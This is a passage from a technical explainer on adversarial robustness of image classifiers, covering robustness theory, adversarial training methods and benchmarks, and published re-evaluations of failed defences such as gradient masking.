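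Even the growth rate depends on the assumptions. If extreme values are somewhat more common than isoperimetry allows, the number of parameters that the theorem requires for a bounded slope falls from nd to about n√d, which is 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. Peter proves that the requirement does weaken in this way for some data, at least when the network is vastly larger than the data set. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower bound on the slope of only √(n/p), without the factor d.

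The law also applies only to networks that fit noise. Without noise, a small network might be able to represent a smooth function that is right everywhere. A developer could also stop training before the network fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke mention experiments in which this helped. Nakkiran's black and white squares are an extreme example, in which the network was robust until it fitted the wrong labels.

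Finally, size alone does not make a network robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. One kind became as robust as the law allows once p reached about nd, while the other, whose first-layer weights stay random, was fragile at every size.

### How many samples robustness takes

Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that capacity is not the main obstacle to robustness on that dataset. One of the networks that Yang and colleagues trained on adversarial examples classified about 93% of the training images correctly under a PGD attack, but only 43.5% of the test images. The architecture could evidently compute a function that is robust around most of the training images, and the algorithm found one, but its robustness generalised poorly to new images.

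*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that such a gap can arise even in a very simple task. The two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, one centred on a vector θ and the other on −θ. The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size, and each coordinate of a data point has independent noise of standard deviation σ. The learner knows all this except θ.

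The learner takes n training samples, reverses the sign of those from the second class, and uses their average, w, as the weights of a linear classifier. This average equals θ plus noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate. On a new point, the classifier's score favours the correct class by about d. With a single training sample, the noise in that score is about σ²√d, so one sample is enough for high accuracy as long as σ is a little smaller than the fourth root of d.

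An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When the noise in w is much larger than θ, this is

shift ≈ 0.8 · ε · d · σ/√n

The noise in the weights largely cancels out on ordinary points, but an attacker can make all of it add up in the same direction. The resulting shift stays below d only if the number of samples, n, is greater than about 0.64ε²σ². When σ is near its upper limit, the required n is proportional to ε²√d.

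With d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, a single sample gives clean accuracy above 99.9% but robust accuracy of only about 50%. Averaging four samples raises robust accuracy above 99%. With d = 1,000,000 and σ = 15.8, one sample is still enough for clean accuracy, but the same robustness requires about forty samples.

No other learning method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random and consider how well it can be estimated from the samples. If there are too few samples, the best estimate of every entry of θ is smaller than ε in absolute value. The attacker can then subtract this estimate from the points of one class and add it to those of the other, which leaves the learner no way to tell the classes apart. When n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every method has a robust error of almost a half, however much computation it uses. A single perturbation per class works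 against every classifier trained on those samples, so the task also reproduces the transfer of adversarial examples between networks.

The √d gap depends on the data. In a second task, every value is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one sample is enough for robustness as well. MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and adding a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images a network needed to become robust. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no noticeable difference.

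Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of three data sets. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took significantly more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These results fit the theory but do not confirm the √d rate, because nobody can change the dimension of photographs without changing anything else.

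### When a robust function exists but is too hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubt that a lack of data is the main obstacle to robustness. They prove that if a family of tasks has robust classifiers, a learner can find one by testing every candidate on a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the Gaussian task, about d samples are enough, but the search may take exponentially long.

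This is weaker evidence against a shortage of data than it seems. If a generator network with unknown weights produces the images of each class, the theorem requires a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of layers. A realistic generator has millions of weights, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

Their main result is a task in which computation is the only obstacle to learning a robust classifier. In almost every direction, both classes have the same Gaussian distribution. In a few hidden directions, the points of one class cluster around certain positions, and those of the other cluster around positions in between. The positions are weighted so that the mean, the variance and many higher moments match those of a Gaussian. Someone who knows the hidden directions can tell the classes apart even after a perturbation, but a learner has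 to find them first, and the usual statistics do not reveal them.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data, need exponentially many queries to learn a robust classifier, even though about d samples contain enough information to learn one. These algorithms include logistic regression and the gradient descent that trains neural networks.

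The task described so far is hard even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, the construction adds one more input, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can read the label perfectly from this input, but any attacker with a budget above ρ can erase the difference, leaving the learner with the original hard problem. The extra input is an extreme case of the useful, non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

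A second construction, in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), removes the restriction to statistical queries. The learner must distinguish random strings of bits from the output of a generator that turns a short random seed into a long string. The generator can produce so few of the possible strings that almost every random string differs from all of them in many places, so a classifier can tolerate very large perturbations. An algorithm given the two prime numbers behind the generator can tell the classes apart quickly, but without them no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, unless a standard assumption in cryptography is false. As in the first construction, adding an input that reveals the label makes the task easy to learn if robustness isn't required.

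Both tasks are artificial, and Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether something similar can be proved for natural data. The best networks now classify just over 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, so CIFAR-10 cannot be as hard as these tasks, where any useful robustness is out of reach. The remaining errors could still be computationally hard to remove, even though people are robust. Their robustness shows that a brain can compute a robust function, but not that an algorithm can learn one efficiently from labelled photographs.

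### What larger models and data sets have achieved

These results imply different effects of scale. Under the law of robustness, using ten times as many parameters lowers the smallest possible slope by a factor of about 3.2, while fitting ten times as many noisy samples raises it by the same factor. In the Gaussian task, more data help until the learner knows θ well enough, and a larger model doesn't help because a linear one is sufficient. In the computationally hard tasks, neither more data nor a larger model helps much.

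In 2025, Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The models with more training data also tended to be larger. When the researchers fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the attack success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by 0.5 points. The selection of images seemed to matter more than their number. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against the most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million curated images. Models from the SigLIP family were trained on about 155 times as many images and were almost as robust.

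The strong effect of size fits the law of robustness better than it fits the Gaussian task, but the comparison is loose. The theorems concern the worst perturbation within a budget, whereas Zimmerli and colleagues used visible changes chosen without the models' gradients. A model can learn to recognise a fox behind a pattern of diamonds and still have a steep slope in some direction that no such pattern follows. Most of the models had also had no training against attacks, so their results are weak evidence of how many samples such training would need. A direct test has to vary network size and data set size separately, train each network to resist perturbations, and then attack it with gradients.

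## Training networks on adversarial examples

Ordinary training does little to remove errors near the training images, because its loss measures the network's performance only at the images themselves. In adversarial training, the program searches at every step for perturbations that fool the current network, then changes the weights to correct those mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues restated it as a single optimisation problem, and most later work builds on their version.

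### The worst-case loss and the training loop

Let θ stand for all the network's weights. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss at each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max of L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

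The attacker solves the inner maximization problem, described earlier, and the developer solves the outer minimization problem. With cross-entropy, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means the network gives the correct class a probability above one half. If the inner maximum for an image is below log 2, no permitted perturbation of that image can cause an error.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their training loop runs as follows:

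1. Draw a batch of labelled images from the training set.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget around it.
3. Keep the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of 2/255, each of which raises the loss and then projects the image back into the budget.
4. Compute the loss of the altered images, using the labels of the original ones.
5. Backpropagate this loss to the weights, adjust them slightly to lower it, and return to line 1.

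Line 5 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions. A slight change in the weights shifts the worst perturbation slightly, but a small shift away from a maximum barely changes the loss. In practice, the theorem's conditions do not hold, because ReLU units are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the worst-case loss fall steadily during training.

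Line 3 takes most of the computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this computation in forward passes through the network. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. A PGD step takes about two, because it needs gradients for the image but not for the weights. Seven PGD steps plus the weight update therefore take about 17, nearly six times as much computation as an ordinary training step. The version that most record-holding networks use, with ten PGD steps and a more complicated loss, takes about 27, or nine times as much.

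The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks learned to classify MNIST digits well from ordinary images, but gave every digit the same label when trained against PGD.

Their large CIFAR-10 network resisted transferred attacks much better than direct ones. Twenty steps of PGD on the network itself lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network of the same design lowered it only to about 86%, and examples made on a second adversarially trained network of that design lowered it to 64.2%. An attacker without access to a robust network can therefore attack it more effectively by training a robust surrogate than by using an ordinary one.

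### Overfitting to a weak attack

Using a single FGSM step instead of PGD would reduce the computation to less than twice that of ordinary training. But Mądry and colleagues found that, with large budgets, networks trained this way did badly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. FGSM produces only one altered image for each original, and the network can learn to recognise these images while still misclassifying others within the budget. The problem is less serious with small budgets, because the loss is nearly linear and FGSM finds almost the same examples as PGD.

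*Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, lists catastrophic overfitting, a failure associated with fast training, among four main challenges for the method. One remedy is to vary the attack without adding steps by changing its starting perturbation, for example by reusing the perturbation that the same image received in the previous pass through the data.

### TRADES

The objective of Mądry and colleagues does not let a developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added such a choice by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

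robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point with a different label. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here f(x) stands for the network's class probabilities rather than its final answer. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the clean one, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A larger weight β puts more emphasis on keeping the output stable. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.)

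The attack inside the training loop now searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, whether or not the output was correct. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, because at the clean image the difference in outputs and its gradient are both zero. The second term does not use the label y, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues used the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy with 1,000 steps of PGD. They obtained 88.6% clean accuracy and 48.9% robust accuracy with β = 1, and 84.9% and 56.4% with β = 6.

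### More data from diffusion models

Adversarial training also overfits in a way that ordinary training usually does not. In 2020, Rice and colleagues observed that robust accuracy on test images rises early in training and then falls, while accuracy on the training images under attack keeps rising. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, measured how well additional training images prevent this overfitting.

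Their synthetic images came from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 alone. They trained a wide residual network with TRADES for 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, so the amount of training was the same with or without synthetic images. When they used synthetic images, these made up 70% of the total. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Synthetic images available | At the best point in training | At the end of training |
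|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without synthetic images, robust accuracy at the end of training was almost 60 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. Adding half a million synthetic images removed the decline late in training. This network gained little from more images, and Wang and colleagues needed a larger network and longer training to benefit from 50 million.

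The quality of the images matters as well as their number. Developers usually measure quality by the FID score, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. When Wang and colleagues shortened the generation process from 20 steps to five, the FID rose from 1.8 to 35.5 and robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%. Even differences that people cannot see seem to matter. Gowal and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 66.1% in 2021 with 100 million images from an older diffusion model, which had an FID of about 3.3. Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% using the same architecture and 50 million images from the newer model.

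The gain fits Schmidt and colleagues' result that achieving robustness takes more samples than achieving clean accuracy. But the diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 training images, so its pictures contain no new observations of cats or ships. The original images evidently hold more information about robust classification than adversarial training extracts from them directly.

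*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used a diffusion model in another way, training classifiers to match its internal representations of the images. This consistently improved adversarial training on several data sets.

### From 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10

Since 2023, most of the progress has come from longer training and different architectures. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% with a wide residual network trained on 500 million synthetic samples. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 75.0% with a vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Earlier transformers had done worse than convolutional networks on small data sets, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With 50 million synthetic images, a small transformer narrowly beat the network of Wang and colleagues,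 which had three times as many parameters. The transformer that reached 75.0% was larger and trained for five times as many epochs.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest score on the RobustBench leaderboard is 75.28%, from a wide residual network with a modification called MeanSparse.

| Year | Network or method | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
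| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.3% | 45.8% (PGD) |
| 2019 | TRADES, β = 6 | none | 84.9% | 56.4% (PGD) |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | added after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 50 million | 95.8% | 75.0% |

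All the figures from 2021 onwards come from AutoAttack. The first two rows used PGD, which tends to give slightly higher figures, so the gain since then is a little larger than it looks.

The MeanSparse result needs more caution than the others. The method modifies a trained network by replacing internal values close to their average with that average. This removes small variations that a perturbation could exploit, with little loss of accuracy. But a replaced value no longer responds to small changes in the image, so no gradient flows back through it and gradient attacks have less information to use. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients, but this is a weak safeguard. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack left accuracy nine points higher than the best gradient attack did. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which has the same architecture without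 MeanSparse, scores only 1.6 points lower, and an attack designed for MeanSparse could easily erase that difference.

Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard no longer follows the field closely.

On ImageNet, researchers usually test with half the budget, 4/255. The best of the 30 models on the leaderboard, a transformer with MeanSparse, has a clean accuracy of 78.8% and a robust accuracy of 62.1%. The 30 models average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy.

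### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out the kind of test that the theories about capacity and data call for. They trained eight sizes of wide residual network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted the loss with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

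loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain if both N and D were unlimited. B and E depend on the quality of the images.

With good images, the most efficient way to use more computation is to enlarge the network and the data set at about the same rate, each roughly with the square root of the computation. With the worst images, more of the computation should go to the network. Capacity and data both limit robustness on CIFAR-10, so enlarging only one wastes computation. Earlier record holders had used networks too large for the amount of data. With the same computation as Wang and colleagues, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.6%, about a percentage point higher than theirs.

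The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. That is about a billion times the computation used for the 73.7% result, so the estimate extrapolates very far from one architecture and one data set. The transformer results suggest that other architectures can use data better. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures more than scale.

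### Attacked images that people also misread

To explore why the ceiling should be below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and later the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. If they had labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

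The researchers classed 727 of the altered images as invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network; one altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. In the rest, they could not make out any object clearly. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

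The close match between the ceiling and the human score is weaker evidence than it seems. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and they misread more than a tenth of the original pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. The attack was also designed to fool the network. An attack designed for people, if anyone could compute one, would presumably fool them more often, so 90.5% does not measure human robust accuracy.

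The finding that some images are invalid is better supported. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, but for several hundred CIFAR-10 images it does not. When people see a different class in the perturbed image, the benchmark counts a network's answer as wrong if it correctly agrees with them. The problem gets worse as networks become more robust, because a robust network responds to features that people also use, and an attack has to change those features to fool it. Perturbations that fool ordinary networks look like noise, and in earlier experiments with such networks, perturbations of this size affected people only slightly.

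### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

The networks in the table above improved in both clean and robust accuracy, but many researchers believe the two conflict. Tsipras and colleagues made the best-known argument for this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019).

The toy task has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong input equals the correct class 95% of the time and its opposite 5% of the time. There are also many weak inputs, say 10,000, each offset by 0.03 toward the correct class, with random variation of standard deviation 1. Their average identifies the class 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it. An attacker who can change every input by 0.06 can move each weak input's offset from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The weak inputs then look exactly like those of the other class, and a classifier that uses their average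 is nearly always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

Any classifier that exceeds 95% accuracy on clean data has to follow the weak inputs when they contradict the strong one. In clean data, such a conflict almost always means that the strong input is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. Under attack, the same conflict appears whenever the strong input is right, which happens 95% of the time. Following the strong input in these conflicts therefore adds at most 95/5, or 19, points of robust accuracy for each percentage point of clean error it causes. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, regardless of how much data and computation were used to train it.

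The weak inputs are what Ilyas and colleagues call useful, non-robust features, and ignoring them lowers accuracy because the one robust feature is imperfect. Accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict here because the classes overlap, so an attacked input from one class can be identical to a clean input from the other. Yang and colleagues replied that photographs are different because their classes lie more than 2ε apart, which always allows a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

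Zhang and colleagues give another example of a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but it depends on how one defines robustness. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stretches of length ε. A perfect classifier has no clean error and a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures. However, moving an input into the next stretch also changes its correct class, so the perfect classifier makes no mistakes under the error-region definition.

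The effects of changing β make it easier to judge whether real networks must make this trade-off. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at about 8/255. Zhang and colleagues used PGD and the other two groups used AutoAttack, so only comparisons within a column are exact.

| β | Zhang and colleagues, no synthetic images | Wang and colleagues, 1 million | Wu and colleagues, 50 million |
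|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.2%, 48.2% | 92.5%, 62.3% | 95.2%, 71.2% |
| 3 | 83.8%, 49.7% | 91.8%, 63.0% | 94.4%, 71.3% |
| 4 | 82.9%, 50.3% | 91.3%, 63.1% | 94.1%, 71.1% |
| 5 | 81.7%, 50.6% | 91.1%, 63.4% | 93.4%, 71.0% |

Without synthetic images, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. With 50 million synthetic images, the same change lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and did not improve robust accuracy. The architectures also differed, so the extra data may not be the only reason for the different results. Still, much of the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues observed seems to come from the limits of their training rather than from the photographs.

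### The gap to ordinary networks

Papers on robust networks seldom report how well an ordinary network would do on the same task. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The table gives their average shortfall in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model of any kind and then against an ordinary network with the same or a related architecture.

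| Data set and budget | Robust models | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10, but it has 100 classes and a tenth as many training images per class. We would expect its large gap if robustness mainly requires more data, though finer distinctions between classes may also be easier to disturb.

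The columns for matched architectures give the better estimate of how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary models also differ in design. For 94 models, however, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used the figure for a related one. For example, one common large network is compared with a much smaller one, which probably makes its shortfall look too small. The averages also include many older models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 are on average 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model, about half the shortfall of the whole group.

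The transformer of Wu and colleagues, which Bunzel's comparison does not include, has a clean accuracy of 95.8%. Ordinary wide residual networks score between 95.3% and 96.0% in Bunzel's data. Comparing these scores favors the transformer, because it was trained on millions of synthetic images that the ordinary networks did not have. To isolate the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy, researchers would have to train the same architecture on the same images with and without adversarial examples.

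### Other norms and larger budgets

A network trained against one kind of perturbation may gain little protection against others. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites several studies in which PGD training worked mainly against the type of attack used in training.

Two linear classifiers illustrate the reason. One uses a single pixel value, which is 0 in one class and 1 in the other. An attacker has to change that value by 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.5 in both the L∞ and L2 norms. The other classifier adds up 3,072 values, each 0.1 above a neutral value in one class and 0.1 below it in the other. Changing every value by 0.1 is enough to fool it, and that perturbation has an L∞ norm of 0.1 but an L2 norm of 5.5. The one-input classifier is therefore five times as robust in the L∞ norm, while the many-input classifier is eleven times as robust in the L2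 norm. As a result, training against L∞ perturbations favours relying on a few strong inputs, and training against L2 perturbations favours spreading the decision over many.

The usual budgets for CIFAR-10, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞, differ just as much. The L2 budget allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, but only 2.3/255 to each value if the attacker changes them all equally. Training within either budget leaves out many perturbations that the other permits. RobustBench ranks networks separately for each budget, and different networks lead. The best L2 result, 87.3%, is therefore a poor guide to how that network would do at 8/255.

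Protection can also end abruptly just above the training budget. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3. It classified 89.3% of digits correctly under their strongest attack at that budget, and did as well or better at smaller ones, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3. A network can resist perturbations of almost black-and-white digits by learning to round each pixel to black or white, but this fails once the perturbations are large enough to make pixels round the wrong way.

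The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had good accuracy under PGD even with L2 perturbations of length 4.5, which seemed much better than its training would suggest. But a perturbation of that length can change 20 pixels completely from black to white, and Tramèr and colleagues needed to change only 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. High accuracy at that length can mean that PGD failed to find the network's errors, or that the network kept its original label after the changes had made a different one correct.

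## Defences that failed and how robustness is tested

When an attack fails, either the network has no errors within the perturbation budget or the attack has missed them. Researchers who propose defences have often concluded that there were no errors when their attacks had only missed them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Many defences leave the errors in place and only make the gradients useless to an attacker, which researchers call gradient masking.

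### How a rounding step hides errors

Suppose a developer rounds every colour value, which can run from 0 to 255, to the nearest multiple of 17 before the image reaches the network, leaving 16 levels. A very small change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the slope of the rounding step is zero, and backpropagation gives an input gradient of zero for every pixel. PGD therefore stays at its random starting point, where it does no more damage than noise, and the network seems almost as accurate under attack as without one.

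The errors are still there. A value of 100 rounds to 102, but if an attacker lowers it by 8, to 92, it rounds to 85. If the values are evenly spread, a budget of 8 can push 8 out of every 17 of them into the next level in whichever direction the attacker wants, and each of those then changes by 17. The average change after rounding is therefore 8, just as it would be without the rounding step. (MNIST's almost black-and-white digits are an exception, since rounding really does protect them against small perturbations.)

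Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get past such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the rounding step and f the network behind it. The attacker runs the image forwards through both as usual, but on the way back treats g as if it had returned its input unchanged:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, calculated at the point g(x)

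The approximation works because the rounded image is close to the original. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations, but it still finds adversarial examples. If a preprocessing step changes the image more drastically, the attacker replaces that step with a similar smooth function when computing gradients.

Thermometer encoding, a defence presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, contains a rounding step of this kind. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They designed an attack for the encoded images, which reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50% at a budget of about 8/255. When they also trained the network against this attack, its accuracy under the attack rose to 80%.

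With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues lowered robust accuracy from 50% to 0% and from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives nearly 50% at this budget, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack that the encoding's inventors used in training.

### Signs of masked gradients

The inventors' own results contained a warning. Adversarial examples that they made on a different network and transferred to theirs lowered its accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without access can do, so the white-box attack must have been missing errors. Athalye and colleagues list this sign and four others:

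- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many small steps, which suggests that the longer attack is getting stuck.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images, although it could replace them with pictures of something else.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds errors within the budget that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

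A defence can pass all these checks and still mask its gradients. But the checks take little effort to run, and if a defence fails even one, its reported robust accuracy is too high.

### Detecting altered inputs

Some defences leave the network unchanged and try to detect and reject adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Against an attacker who knew the detector, five added no robustness and three added a little. The other two helped only on simple data sets.

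One of the detectors was a second network that took the activations inside a CIFAR-10 classifier as input. It caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of examples from their stronger attack, even though that attack was not designed to evade the detector. This version also rejected 28% of normal images. If one image in a thousand were an attack, a detector with these rates would raise about 345 false alarms for every attack it caught.

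An attacker who knows the detector can include it in the search. Let d be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags an image. Carlini and Wagner treat "flagged" as an extra class with the score

score for "flagged" = (d + 1) × the highest logit of the ordinary classes

When d is positive, "flagged" has the highest score, and when d is negative, an ordinary class does. The classifier and detector together behave like a single network with one more class, and an ordinary targeted attack on it produces images that fool both. Against the detector inside the CIFAR-10 classifier, the average L2 length of the perturbation rose only from 0.169 to 0.227, and people still could not see the difference.

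Keeping the detector secret did not help much either. In one test on MNIST, the attacker trained a separate copy of a defended network on different digit images and attacked the copy. These examples fooled the real defence 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% longer than those needed to fool an undefended network.

Other detectors relied on statistical differences between normal and altered images. One was based on the finding that adversarial MNIST digits place more weight on directions in which normal digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the picture, where normal digits are almost always pure black and the attacks had made faint changes. An attacker can avoid this difference by leaving the border alone, and it does not appear in CIFAR-10 photographs. Another detector flagged images whose activations were unusual for their predicted class. On CIFAR-10,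 80% of the adversarial examples were more typical by this measure than the originals.

Detectors fail because they rely on properties of particular attacks or data sets that an attacker can avoid. A learned detector also makes errors. The attacker must find an input that both the classifier and the detector get wrong, and gradients make this almost as easy as fooling the classifier alone.

### Cleaning the input

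A defence can also try to remove the perturbation before classification. The simplest filters blur the image, crop it or compress it as a JPEG file. These often work against an attacker who does not expect them, because a perturbation computed for exact pixel values may no longer cause an error after filtering. But a filter followed by a network is also a function from images to labels, and the attacker can search for the errors of the combination. Blurring, for example, is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the blurring filter and the network together, they needed no larger a perturbation than they did without the filter.

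More elaborate filters use a generative model that has learned what normal images look like. PixelDefend searches near the input for the image to which the model assigns the highest probability, and passes that image to the classifier. Its inventors thought nobody could attack the whole system, because calculating gradients through the long search took too much computation and the gradients shrank to almost zero. Athalye and colleagues skipped the search on the backward pass, as they had skipped the rounding step.

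Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect replacement step would leave these images unchanged, but the real one altered them enough that many no longer fooled the classifier. A BPDA attack on the whole defence succeeded only 45% of the time, the lowest rate against any of the defences that masked their gradients.

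### Adding randomness

Some defences randomly change the image or the network each time an image is classified, so an attacker cannot know in advance which version will be used. One defence presented at ICLR 2018 resized each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331×331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its inventors tested it against an attack that covered a few fixed combinations, and called an attack over many more "computationally impossible".

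An attacker using expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, needs to try only a few random combinations at each step. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce the accuracy of this defence to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

Another defence randomly switched off units inside the network. Its original evaluation used only a single gradient step, computed from one random version of the network. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% with perturbations of about 8/255.

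Randomness makes each gradient unreliable, but most random versions of a useful classifier must classify a normal image correctly, so the versions have much in common, including many of their errors. The attacker's task is still harder, because a perturbation must work against all the versions at once. The most effective of the ten detectors ran an image through the network 30 times with random units switched off and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. To evade it on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations about five times as long as without the detector. These were still invisible to people, though roughly as long as an attack needs to transfer between networks.

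The table gives results for several of the ICLR defences, each at a budget its inventors chose. The first row shows thermometer encoding without adversarial training.

| Defence | Data set | Accuracy under the inventors' strongest attack | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
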